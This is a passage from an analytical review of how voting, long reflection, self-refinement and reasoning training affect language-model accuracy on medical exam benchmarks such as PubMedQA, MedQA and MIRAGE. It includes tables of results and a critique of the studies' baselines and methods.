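| MedGemma 27B | 74.7% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.1% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0% | 68.4% | 70.1% | 72.1% | 61.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.1% | 56.2% | 74.3% | 75.2% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.3% | 64.7% | 70.1% | 76.0% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 58.5% | 58.6% | 63.1% | 67.3% | 59.0% |

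With long reflection, every model scored 7 to 13 points below its own best result. This slightly overstates the loss, because the best of eight settings on the test questions is partly due to chance. But the drop from 128 to 1,024 tokens, which involves no such selection, is still 6 to 11 points. Compared with direct answering, long reflection clearly lowered accuracy only for the two MedGemma models, while the three general models scored slightly or moderately higher.

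Voting did little harm. It scored below a single chain-of-thought only for MedGemma 27B, and that difference is within the margin of error. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula suggest that voting is protected because its samples are independent, so a chain that abandons a right answer can't affect the others. However, each sample was only about 200 tokens long, much shorter than the reflections that did harm. A vote over several long reflections, which they propose as future work, would test the idea more fairly.

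### The same methods without evidence

The second table covers three sets of questions that the models had to answer from memory. The first is PubMedQA again, without the abstracts. The second, MIRAGE, has 7,663 questions, 71% of them from MedQA and MedMCQA and the rest from PubMedQA without abstracts, the medical parts of MMLU, and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The third has 655 questions from Israel's 2022 board exams for resident physicians. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula chose it because models are less likely to have seen recent exams from outside the United States during training.

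| Questions | Model | Direct | One chain-of-thought | Vote over 5 | Reflection, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, no abstract | MedGemma 27B | 43.3% | 35.3% | 42.1% | 50.0% |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 21.2% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 42.1% |
| | MedGemma 4B | 33.4% | 24.2% | 32.5% | 39.1% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 24.2% | 20.1% | 23.9% | 40.1% |
| | Gemma 3 1B | 40.2% | 18.0% | 33.7% | 40.1% |
| MIRAGE | MedGemma 27B | 59.9% | 61.7% | 76.9% | 80.1% |
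| | Gemma 3 27B | 55.3% | 58.4% | 61.2% | 66.8% |
| | MedGemma 4B | 47.2% | 46.6% | 49.2% | 50.6% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 44.1% | 40.2% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| | Gemma 3 1B | 34.6% | 27.7% | 27.3% | 46.2% |
| Israeli board exams | MedGemma 27B | 48.1% | 54.5% | 57.3% | 60.3% |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% | 53.6% | 52.1% | 51.0% |
| | MedGemma 4B | 37.3% | 36.9% | 37.0% | 43.2% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 35.7% | 34.0% | 37.6% | 50.2% |
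| | Gemma 3 1B | 28.4% | 21.5% | 31.2% | 39.5% |

Long reflection beats direct answering in 14 of the 15 rows and ties in the other. It raised MedGemma 27B's accuracy from 43.3% to 50.0% on PubMedQA and by 20 percentage points on MIRAGE.

On MIRAGE, voting improved on a single chain-of-thought by 15.2 points for MedGemma 27B, but by less than 3 points for every other model. It did nothing for Gemma 3 1B, whose single chain-of-thought scored 27.7%, about the same as random guessing (about 27.6%), because voting over random guesses doesn't make them more accurate.

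On the Israeli exams, MedGemma 27B gained 2.8 points from voting, close to the typical gain on MedQA. The 1B model gained 9.7 points, but it started below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. No model reached the 65% pass mark with any method, while the median physician scored between 70% and 80%, depending on the specialty. Medical training didn't reliably help. Gemma 3 4B reached 52.5% with 512 tokens of reflection, while the medically trained MedGemma 4B never got above 43.2%.

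### Weak baselines

Some of the starting scores are so low that a gain may have little to do with better medical reasoning. On PubMedQA without the abstract, always answering "yes" would score 55.2%, and none of the 40 combinations of model and method reached that. Gemma 3 27B's direct score of 21.2% is well below the 33% expected from guessing at random among three options.

A preference for "maybe" could explain this. It is a natural reply to a question about a study one hasn't seen, but it is right only 11% of the time. A model that knew nothing about the studies and answered "maybe" to 77% of the questions and "yes" to the rest would score about 21%. If it answered "maybe" to only 30%, it would score about 42%. These are almost exactly Gemma 3 27B's scores before and after long reflection, so the doubling of its accuracy could come entirely from answering "maybe" less often. Counting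 each model's "maybe" answers would show whether this happened.

The general models also started low when they had the abstract. Google's own single-run PubMedQA scores are 68.4% for Gemma 3 4B and 73.4% for Gemma 3 27B, but their direct scores in the 2026 study were 60.3% and 60.0%. Voting raised the 27B model by 10 points to 70.1%, still below its published score. The MedGemma models came much closer to their published scores. They were trained on PubMedQA questions, so they had probably learned what kind of answer those questions require. The 2026 study used all 1,000 expert-labelled questions, so the MedGemma models may also have seen some of them in training.

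On MIRAGE, MedGemma 27B has the low baseline. Google reports that it scores 87.7% on MedQA and 74.2% on MedMCQA. At those rates, it would correctly answer about 4,220 of the 5,456 MIRAGE questions that come from those two sets. With a single chain of thought, it answered about 4,730 MIRAGE questions correctly in total, which would mean it got only 510 of the other 2,207 right, fewer than guessing would produce. Its accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA or both must therefore have been much lower than Google reports. Some difference is reasonable because Google used extra inference-time computation. But voting and long reflection, which reached 76.9% and 80.1%, may largely have restored performance that a better single prompt would have shown.

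Part of the difference may come from how answers were worded or read. The program failed to extract an answer from 0.5% to 2% of responses, too few to explain such gaps if the failures were spread evenly across the question sets. But those rates are averages, and the failures could be concentrated in one set. A second language model then judged whether each extracted answer matched the official one, and it agreed with a human on 198 of the 200 responses checked.

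MedGemma 4B's results with the abstract also suggest that something other than reasoning length affected the scores. One chain-of-thought scored 56.2%, while reflection with a 128-token minimum scored 75.2%, although both began with the same prompt and 128 tokens is about the length of one ordinary response. Voting raised the score to 74.3%. Even if wrong samples split evenly between the two other options, five independent votes could raise an average accuracy of 56.2% to only about 72%. Sampling error could explain the remaining two points, but it seems more likely that the single run was unusually poor, perhaps because of intermittent answer-format problems, which voting would remove as easily as faulty reasoning.

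### Is it overthinking?

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula attribute the losses from long reflection to "overthinking". When the prompt contains good evidence, the model usually interprets it correctly in its first answer, and each further round is another chance to abandon that answer. The model is less certain without such evidence, and more time helps it organise relevant information from its training.

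The main evidence is how often two models abandoned answers that were initially right. MedGemma 4B abandoned 13.2% of them on PubMedQA with the abstract, while MedGemma 27B abandoned only 1.8% on MIRAGE without evidence. But the second model is nearly seven times as large and answered different questions, and either difference could account for the gap. Comparing one model's results on PubMedQA with and without the abstract would be more informative.

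The spoil rates are also hard to interpret because the accuracy of the first answers is uncertain. Reflection begins with the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, which gave MedGemma 4B 56.2%. If that was the accuracy of its first answers, reflection raised it by 7.6 points to 63.8% and repaired about a third of the mistakes. If the model instead started at the 75.2% it scored with the 128-token minimum, spoiling 13.2% of the right answers would leave 65.3%, which is above the final score even if it repaired no mistakes. The same spoil rate could therefore accompany either a clear gain or a clear loss.

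MedGemma 27B's accuracy on MIRAGE rose from 61.7% to 80.1% with a spoil rate of 1.8%, so it must have repaired half of its wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo repaired as large a share on MMLU but abandoned far more of its right answers. MedGemma's combination of many repairs and few losses would be surprising if it were recalling facts from memory, but much less so if many of its first answers had only been badly formatted.

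The wording of the continuation prompt could also be responsible, since it reads almost like an invitation to change the answer. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula acknowledge this but point out that the same prompt helped without the abstract and hurt with it, so the wording can't be the only cause. A simpler explanation is that each model repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones at the same rates with or without the abstract. If MedGemma 27B repaired 33% of its wrong chain-of-thought answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, its accuracy would fall from 77.4% to 70.1% with the abstract and rise from 35.3% to 50.0% without it, which matches the measured scores. For Gemma 3 27B, a repair rate of 35% and a spoil rate of 27% also reproduce the measured scores. Two rates can often fit two results, so this doesn't prove that the rates were constant, but it shows that the pattern can arise without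 any special tendency to overthink evidence. Supplying the abstract raises first-answer accuracy, which leaves fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil, and that alone can turn a gain into a loss.

First-answer accuracy can't fully explain the difference, though. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, reviewing its answers made GPT-4o more accurate on MedQA and less accurate on PubMedQA, even though it had started 17 points higher on MedQA. To break even, it had to repair wrong answers at more than seven times the rate it spoiled right ones on MedQA, but at only 2.4 times that rate on PubMedQA. Either it could repair a smaller share of its mistakes on PubMedQA, or it abandoned right answers more easily there.

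The answer key could explain the first possibility, and the "maybe" option could explain the second. Reflection can't reliably fix an answer that is marked wrong only because of a disputable label. A reviewer looking for other interpretations of a study will nearly always find one, such as a small sample or an unmeasured difference between groups, which makes "maybe" a more likely answer. On a diagnosis question, the same search may turn up a decisive finding, like the hormone level in the calcium example.

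A direct test of overthinking would repeat long reflection on BioASQ's yes/no questions, with the relevant papers supplied. *SEMA-RAG* describes these questions as written by experts to reflect what biomedical researchers need to know, with no "maybe" option. If accuracy still fell as the reasoning grew longer, the case for overthinking would be much stronger, especially if accuracy also fell with a neutral continuation prompt of the same length.

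## Do harder questions and weaker models gain more?

Harder questions and weaker models leave more wrong answers to correct, but extra inference-time work doesn't reliably correct them. On a set of medical questions that most models get wrong, voting lowered the average score of each of the four models tested, and self-refinement added about one point for three of them. The benefit depends largely on whether a question is hard because the model lacks a fact, because the answer takes many steps, or because two options are almost equally convincing.

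### What makes a question hard

When a model fails to produce a fact, extra reasoning helps more if the model has stored that fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between facts that a model has stored but fails to produce when asked directly and facts it has not stored. When reasoning models could think before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts and less than 20% of the others. Voting can help with a stored fact if enough samples recall it. If the model has not stored the fact, the samples are guesses and a self-critique has nothing to check them against, but retrieval can supply the fact.

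Both methods are better suited to questions that need long chains of inference. Suppose a diagnosis takes five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. The whole chain is then right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Taking the most common answer from five chains raises this to about 67%, even if every faulty chain ends at the same wrong option, and the gain is larger if they end at different ones. Self-critique can also recheck each step against the details of the case.

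Two answers are harder to separate when they are almost equally plausible. If a model picks the better of two options 52% of the time, taking the majority of eleven votes raises its accuracy only to about 55%. If it picks the better option 48% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 45%. Self-review can also go wrong, because the model will find an argument for either option. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with diabetes and earlier abdominal surgery whose bowel was obstructed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, first correctly chose scar tissue from the surgery as the cause, then considered nerve damage from the diabetes and switched its answer.

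A clinical expert reviewed GPT-4.1's reasoning on *PersianMedQA* (2025), a set of medical questions in Persian and English. The expert found that the model sometimes lacked a fact, reasoned badly from facts it had, or failed to tell similar options apart. It also applied treatment protocols from outside Iran. Taking a majority vote across samples would probably not fix this error, because most samples would follow the same foreign protocol.

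### Recall questions and reasoning questions

Extra reasoning might help mainly on questions that require it. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, tested this by sorting 12,609 questions from 11 sets into recall and reasoning. To sort them, they trained a small language model on the expert labels that come with MedXpertQA. It matched those labels on 81 of 100 held-out questions, and a medical expert matched them on 79. A program that only counted words matched them 72% of the time, so the labels partly reflect question length.

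By this classification, only a third of the questions mainly test reasoning. The share is 98% in MedBullets, 65% in MedQA, 9% in MedMCQA and 4% in PubMedQA. The table gives accuracy for two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Questions | Llama, direct | Llama, vote over 64 | Llama, chain-of-thought | Qwen, direct | Qwen, vote over 64 | Qwen, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
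| All sets, recall | 48.4% | 50.6% | 56.9% | 51.5% | 53.0% | 54.5% |
| All sets, reasoning | 36.0% | 36.5% | 40.7% | 35.3% | 35.7% | 36.0% |
| MedQA, recall | 52.0% | 53.2% | 70.7% | 50.9% | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| MedQA, reasoning | 52.6% | 53.4% | 60.7% | 51.5% | 52.2% | 54.0% |
| MedMCQA, recall | 46.9% | 51.0% | 58.9% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| MedMCQA, reasoning | 50.1% | 57.1% | 60.2% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 50.4% |
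| MMLU, recall | 54.4% | 54.3% | 60.6% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 62.3% |
| MMLU, reasoning | 52.0% | 55.3% | 65.4% | 44.1% | 47.5% | 58.1% |
| MedXpertQA, recall | 12.5% | 13.3% | 16.1% | 12.0% | 12.9% | 12.6% |
| MedXpertQA, reasoning | 14.0% | 13.7% | 13.8% | 12.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% |

Overall, chain-of-thought helped more on recall questions than on reasoning questions, by 8.5 points against 4.7 for Llama and 3.0 against 0.7 for Qwen. The mix of question sets explains part of the gap, since 40% of the reasoning questions come from MedXpertQA, where both models score only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. But recall questions also gained more within MedQA, while reasoning questions gained more within MMLU. Writing about a topic may help models recall stored facts, as the *Empty Shelves* results suggest, which would explain the recall gains.

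Voting added 2.2 and 1.5 points on recall questions and about half a point on reasoning questions. This only partly tests self-consistency, because Thapa and colleagues treat voting and chain-of-thought as separate methods. The votes seem to have been direct answers, which vary less than answers reached through chain-of-thought.

Larger models may gain more from chain-of-thought. On *PersianMedQA*, it added about 2 points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the largest gains on clinical questions, but almost nothing for two smaller models.

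In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B decide when to reason, using a prompt that told them to answer directly if a question needed no reasoning. Compared with always reasoning, this cut running time by 13% to 45%. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points in six of the eight combinations of model and question set, and rose in the other two. The largest change was a gain of 5.7 points for Qwen on HEAD-QA, or 14 of 244 questions. The skipped reasoning would therefore have added little accuracy on average, although the experiment doesn't show whether the models skipped it on recall questions.

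When the prompt instead specified how long Qwen's reasoning should be, accuracy peaked at roughly 200 to 300 words and then declined. *MedCoG* (2026) also found that structured reasoning helped most on a hard subset, and that on the full set, skipping it for simple questions scored higher than always using it.

### Questions that most models get wrong

Shao and colleagues built the most direct test of prompting methods on hard medical questions, first released as MedAgentsBench. They started from eight question sets and kept the questions that fewer than half of their tested models answered correctly. Medical students then checked the result and removed 21 faulty questions, including one whose answer key named the wrong nerve as controlling chewing. The final benchmark has 862 questions in nine subsets. Two of the subsets come from MedXpertQA, which labels its questions as testing reasoning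 or understanding.

Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, for one chain-of-thought answer, then voting, then Self-Refine.

| Hard subset | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 24.7 / 21.7 / 31.0 | 44.0 / 42.3 / 45.3 | 48.0 / 49.7 / 50.7 | 56.7 / 55.0 / 52.7 |
| PubMedQA | 14.3 / 13.3 / 13.3 | 11.3 / 7.3 / 15.0 | 13.7 / 15.0 / 20.0 | 15.0 / 14.7 / 17.3 |
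| MedMCQA | 23.3 / 22.3 / 24.3 | 31.3 / 32.7 / 29.3 | 24.7 / 24.7 / 27.3 | 27.7 / 26.0 / 27.7 |
| MedBullets | 17.6 / 15.7 / 17.6 | 30.7 / 31.1 / 33.3 | 43.8 / 40.4 / 39.7 | 49.1 / 50.2 / 50.9 |
| MMLU | 26.0 / 27.9 / 29.7 | 31.1 / 31.5 / 36.1 | 32.4 / 30.6 / 33.8 | 38.4 / 37.9 / 36.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.7 / 35.7 / 32.0 | 37.7 / 39.7 / 33.3 | 29.0 / 17.3 / 30.0 | 40.3 / 38.3 / 31.7 |
| MedExQA | 15.7 / 16.3 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 20.7 / 20.3 | 15.0 / 16.3 / 16.0 | 19.7 / 18.7 / 22.0 |
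| MedXpertQA, reasoning | 7.3 / 7.7 / 9.0 | 14.3 / 14.0 / 16.0 | 29.3 / 26.3 / 28.7 | 28.0 / 28.0 / 32.8 |
| MedXpertQA, understanding | 12.3 / 14.0 / 14.0 | 14.0 / 13.7 / 16.7 | 18.3 / 16.0 / 17.0 | 22.7 / 22.3 / 22.3 |
| Average | 19.7 / 19.4 / 20.8 | 26.2 / 25.9 / 27.3 | 28.2 / 26.3 / 29.2 | 33.0 / 32.3 / 32.7 |

Voting beat a single chain-of-thought in 12 of the 36 comparisons and lost in 21. The average losses are small except for o1-mini, where most of the drop comes from MMLU-Pro. An earlier version of the paper reported average gains of 2 to 3 points from voting. Medprompt, which raised GPT-4's score to 90% on the full MedQA test, also scored below plain chain-of-thought here for every model except o3-mini.

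Self-Refine won 22 comparisons and lost 12. Its average gains of about one point equal roughly nine questions, so each is weak evidence alone, but three models gained nearly the same amount. It did worst on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and three of the four models lost between 3.7 and 8.6 points.

Revision can correct an error that a vote would miss, as in one case of a bone infection after a cat bite. The model first answered vancomycin, a common choice for severe bone infections. On review, it considered which bacteria cats carry and switched to the right drug. When three simulated experts discussed the same case, all of them overlooked the bite, and their agreement reinforced the error. Self-critique has the best chance of working when, as here, the question contains the necessary information and the model has the knowledge to use it.

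Shao and colleagues selected questions that most models get wrong, which probably hurts voting. Such questions are more likely to have an especially tempting wrong option or a disputable answer key, and more samples from one model will tend to repeat the error. On the PubMedQA subset, every score in the table is below the 33% expected from guessing among three options, and voting lowered GPT-4o's score from 11.3% to 7.3%. These results may therefore not apply to every question that a doctor would find difficult.

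The way questions were selected may also exaggerate the benefit of chain-of-thought over direct answering. GPT-4o-mini scored 11.0% with direct answering and 19.7% with chain-of-thought. If the direct answers helped decide which questions to keep, the 11.0% score reflects some chance errors that a fresh attempt wouldn't repeat. Comparing chain-of-thought, voting and Self-Refine with each other avoids most of this problem because all three used fresh answers.

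More elaborate systems gained more but cost more. AFlow, which searches for a good sequence of model calls, raised GPT-4o's score to 29.8%. MDAgents, in which several copies of a model take different roles, raised o3-mini's to 35.2%, the highest average. But according to Shao and colleagues, GPT-4o with agent systems scored 25% to 30% at 10 to 100 times the inference cost of o3-mini answering directly, which scored 27.8%. On the weaker GPT-4o-mini, MedAgents scored 18.3%, while SPO, which optimises the prompt, scored 20.1% at a much lower cost.

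### Why weak models give voting poor samples

Small weaknesses in reasoning compound across steps. In the five-step diagnosis, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, instead of 90%, gets the whole chain right only 33% of the time. If the faulty chains all end at the same option, voting over five samples lowers accuracy to 20%. If they split evenly among three wrong options, the right answer is still the most common, but only by a small margin, so the vote needs many samples to find it.

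Sadanandan and Behzadan show that a small medical model can reason poorly. On MedMCQA, chain-of-thought prompting made MedGemma 4B miss 750 questions that it got right when answering directly, and fixed only 512 of its wrong answers, which accounts for the 5.7-point drop in its accuracy. The published counts imply higher scores than the paper reports, but the same drop. When asked which drug treats acute gout, the model identified colchicine as effective, then discussed side effects and chose allopurinol, which doctors use to prevent attacks.

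Some of this loss may come from how the program extracted answers. It took the first valid letter in each output, even when the 256-token limit had cut the reasoning short. One published output discusses option A first, runs out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, and is counted as an answer of A. With chain-of-thought, the model appeared to choose A 52.3% of the time, up from 45.9%, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time. The researchers report that only 2.1% of outputs were unreadable, but that figure wouldn't include misread answers.

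Voting over different option orders and picking the most probable option letter each recovered about 4 points. The larger MedGemma 27B reached 64.5% with the option-letter method on 1,000 questions. The paper also describes voting over sampled chains of thought but reports no result for it, so it doesn't show whether ordinary self-consistency would have recovered the lost points.

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined samples from two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, on maths problems. Five samples from Qwen contained 3.8 different answers on average, and the winning answer had at most two votes on 72% of the problems. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a right greedy answer with a wrong one, the wrong answer won with at most two votes. The right answer was often among the samples but lost the vote.

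They then compressed each model to four bits per parameter, which made the models less accurate and their sampled answers more varied. The benefit of voting shrank in three of four comparisons. On the harder problems, the compressed Qwen got 12.5% right with one greedy answer and 9.5% with voting, which corrected 8 of 200 answers but made 14 correct ones wrong. On the easier problems, however, compression raised the benefit from 1.5 to 4.0 points. Each result comes from only one set of samples. Answers to multiple-choice medical questions would vary less because there are only a few options, but bad reasoning could also reach the right one by luck.

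Weak models also have trouble abandoning a wrong answer. Thapa and colleagues started each model's response with a wrong option and a remark that it might be mistaken. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 34.5% on recall questions and from 36.0% to 18.7% on reasoning questions, while GPT-4o lost 5.0 and 3.5 points, respectively. Because the wrong answers were planted, these drops don't measure how often models correct their own mistakes. But they suggest that a weak model is likely to keep a wrong first answer, especially on a case that takes several steps.

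*O1 Replication Journey* (2025) likewise suggests that longer reasoning helps only when a model has enough medical knowledge. Methods that made the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reason longer raised its MedQA accuracy by up to 11.4 points, and adding voting to these methods improved it little further.

### Is there a middle range where extra work pays most?

With harder questions or weaker models, more answers start out wrong, so extra inference-time work should help more. But the model's most common answer is also more likely to be wrong, so voting should help less or do harm.

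The self-refinement results on the hard medical questions only weakly support the first prediction. The three models with the lowest chain-of-thought averages gained about a point, and the strongest model lost 0.3 points. But GPT-4o-mini gained only 1.1 points, even though about 80% of its initial answers were wrong. If review changed one in five of its right answers to wrong ones, it corrected only about 6% of the answers that were initially wrong.

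The second prediction fits the voting results better. Voting typically adds 2 to 5 points on the full MedQA test, but it lowered three of four models' scores on the hard subset. Bahuguna's results on graduate-level science questions are mixed. On the 151 questions reserved for confirming the findings, voting left Qwen2.5-7B at 31.8%, while Llama-3-8B, which started close to guessing, rose from 25.2% to 30.5%. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that more samples lower accuracy on hard questions and raise it on easy ones. Answering the hard questions only once improved results when the researchers told the model which ones they were, but made almost no difference when the model classified the questions itself, because it tended to label them easy.

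Together with the small gains on questions that models already answer reliably, this suggests that voting helps most in a middle range, where the right answer is the most common one but a single sample often misses it. The best evidence that hard questions can gain as much from extra computation comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), which asked a model 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions 20 times each and grouped them by how often it was right. Extra computation added 8.5 points to the middle group's starting accuracy of 53.0% and 9.0 points to the hard group's 8.4%. The easy group gained little.

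A plain vote is unlikely to explain the gain on the hard group, since the 8.4% accuracy there is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. A method that revises answers or combines their reasoning can produce an answer that was rare among the original samples. The pattern of gains in the middle range may therefore fit voting better than other methods that use the same amount of computation.

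Very different mixes of questions can produce the same average score, so the middle range does not correspond to a range of benchmark scores either. This fits the lack of a clear trend in voting gains among the weaker models tested on MedQA. To test the idea in medicine, researchers could sample many answers to each question, use half of them to group questions by how often the model is right, and measure the benefit of voting on the other half. Splitting the samples would prevent chance results in the first half from creating the pattern.

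## What is left to gain with models trained to reason before answering?

Voting still seems to add a little accuracy to models trained to reason, but each vote takes more compute because each answer is much longer. Telling such a model to keep thinking after it has finished adds almost nothing on medical questions, and sometimes leads it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The model has already learned in training to work step by step and do some self-checking in its first answer.

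### How reasoning moved from the prompt into training

Ordinary chain-of-thought usually runs straight from question to answer. In *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, Xia, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe behaviors that are rare in ordinary chain-of-thought but common in the longer reasoning of models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The model pauses to assess its work, often with the word "wait", rechecks steps, returns to an earlier step after finding an error, and tries another approach when one fails. On the calcium question, it might reject cancer because of the high hormone level before answering, so a separate critique prompt would mostly repeat the same check.

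Developers teach these habits in two main ways. They can fine-tune a model on long solutions from a stronger reasoning model, which limits it to roughly what the stronger one can do. Or they can use reinforcement learning on questions that a program can grade. In a common version, the model answers each question several times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and three of eight are right, the average is 0.375, so each right answer is 0.625 above it and each wrong one is 0.375 below. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

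Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or mainly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Xia and colleagues cite evidence for both views. If the training mainly adds reliability, voting has less to add, because the training has already provided some of the same benefit. This fits Althoubi's finding that Qwen3 had far fewer questions on which most samples were wrong when it used reasoning.

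### o1-preview and Medprompt

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), a team from Microsoft and OpenAI, compared it with GPT-4 models. These included GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, a prompting method that combines worked examples similar to the question, chain-of-thought, and a majority vote over answers from repeated runs with the options shuffled.

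| Question set | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | o1-preview, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 84.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MedMCQA | 76.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| MMLU anatomy | 88.2% | 89.6% | 93.3% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 89.1% | 95.8% | 93.6% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 97.4% | 95.2% | 97.0% |

On MedQA, o1-preview got about 51 questions wrong with a plain prompt, while GPT-4 Turbo got about 125 wrong with the full Medprompt procedure. Not all of that difference comes from training to reason, because o1-preview was also a newer model. GPT-4o, released between the two, reached about 92% accuracy with Medprompt, which reduces o1-preview's lead from about 6 percentage points to about 4.

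o1-preview did not lead everywhere. Medprompt was ahead on MMLU clinical knowledge by about six questions. On an official practice test for Step 3 of the US exam, o1-preview scored 80.7%, GPT-4o 80.6% and the original GPT-4 81.3%. When models of such different strength score the same, something other than reasoning may be holding them back, perhaps faulty or incomplete questions.

Nori and colleagues then tested the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview, averaging three runs of each test because the model's temperature was fixed at 1. Five worked examples clearly lowered its accuracy on MedQA, and on the other test sets examples were mostly neutral or harmful. Nori and colleagues suggest that the examples confused the model. The examples also contained only questions and answer letters, so they included no reasoning that could add to the model's own. A more detailed description of the task helped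 slightly.

Voting over runs with shuffled answer options was the only technique that improved accuracy on every set, but the gain on MedQA must have been small. Nori and colleagues report about 96% for the five-run vote, and o1-preview had scored 96.0% with a plain prompt, so the gain was at most about half a point, or six questions.

They also worked out what it cost to answer all 1,273 MedQA questions at October 2024 prices:

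| Method | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with worked examples | About 88% | About $5 |
| GPT-4o with Medprompt | About 92% | About $50 |
| o1-preview, vote over five runs | About 96% | About $500 |

If one run of o1-preview cost a fifth of the last figure, the four extra runs added about $400 and produced at most about six more correct answers. A single run of o1-preview was cheaper and more accurate than Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo, so the money was better spent on the stronger model than on elaborate prompting of the old one.

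Voting lowered the average scores of o1-mini and o3-mini in tests by Shao and colleagues, but those tests included only questions that most models get wrong. Nori and colleagues used whole question sets, where the right answer gets the most votes far more often.

They also tested whether a prompt could make o1-preview think for longer. One prompt described an emergency and asked for the fastest possible answer. Another told the model to take all the time it needed and said the user would be "very sad" if it answered quickly and got the question wrong. The second prompt produced many more reasoning tokens, and accuracy tended to rise with the number of tokens. The prompts differ in more than the time they allow, but the result suggests that o1-preview did not always think for long enough by default.

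### A test on a new exam

To check that o1-preview was not just remembering old public questions, Nori and colleagues tested it on questions from Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after the model's training data ended. They removed questions with images or several right answers and kept the remaining 275, each with five options, in Japanese.

o1-preview answered 270 correctly, 15 more than GPT-4o, on an exam where the pass mark is usually around 80%. It did better on the long questions, which typically describe a patient, than on the short ones, and its lead over the other models was also wider there. This supports the idea that trained reasoning helps most when a question contains a lot to work through. Voting and Medprompt raised its score further, although with five wrong answers left they could not raise it much.

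### Training a small model to think longer

OpenAI hides o1-preview's reasoning, so outsiders cannot see what the model does with extra time. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, made open models that anyone can examine. They prepared the training data in four steps:

1. They collected about 196,000 questions from MedMCQA, MedQA, HEAD-QA and PubMedQA.
2. They dropped every question that Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-32B could already answer, which left about 37,000.
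3. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning and an answer for each, and they kept the roughly 23,000 cases where the answer was right and the question did not overlap with the tests.
4. From these they picked 1,000 that covered many medical fields and all four sources.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each collection and Qwen2.5-32B on the small one, without reinforcement learning. The table compares the fine-tuned models with the original models, which received a chain-of-thought prompt.

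| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | m1-7B, 1,000 traces | m1-7B, 23,000 traces | Qwen2.5-32B | m1-32B, 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 64.5% | 71.0% | 75.8% | 74.9% | 83.5% |
| MedMCQA | 56.1% | 58.3% | 62.5% | 64.3% | 67.3% |
| PubMedQA | 72.6% | 77.5% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 77.6% |
| MedBullets, five options | 42.9% | 52.0% | 59.7% | 54.2% | 67.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% | 14.6% | 25.5% |
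| Average of all ten tests | 53.4% | 57.8% | 60.3% | 61.0% | 68.2% |

Training on a thousand examples raised the 32B model's average by more than 7 points and put it ahead of Qwen2.5-72B, which did not have this training, by about the same margin. The 32B model improved on MedBullets even though MedBullets was not among the training sources, so that gain did not come only from practice on the same kind of question.

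Small differences in these results mean little. The paper reports two averages for the 7B model with the 1,000-trace recipe, 57.8% and 56.6%, and two with the 23,000-trace recipe, 60.3% and 58.8%. It claims that choosing hard questions and choosing varied questions each add between 0.3 and 1.1 points, which is less than the 1.2 and 1.5 point gaps between the averages reported for the same recipe.

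Huang and colleagues varied the thinking budget at test time, the maximum number of tokens a model may write before it must answer. Accuracy rose with the budget for all three models up to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell.

Part of that rise may come from letting the model finish, since a model that has to answer after a few hundred tokens may be only halfway through comparing the options. The 4,000-token limit may also have more to do with how these models were trained than with medicine. Most of their training examples were around 1,000 tokens long and few exceeded 3,000, so they had little training on longer reasoning. The training examples for s1, the maths project that m1 copied, ran from about 2,500 to more than 15,000 tokens.

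### Forcing the model to continue

Huang and colleagues also used a method from s1. Whenever the model produced the marker that ends its thinking, a program replaced the marker with the word "Wait", forcing the model to continue. This often led to a useful second check on maths problems, but accuracy on the medical sets barely changed, however many times they repeated it. They allowed 2,048 tokens in total for these runs, so a typical model had room for about one more pass of ordinary length.

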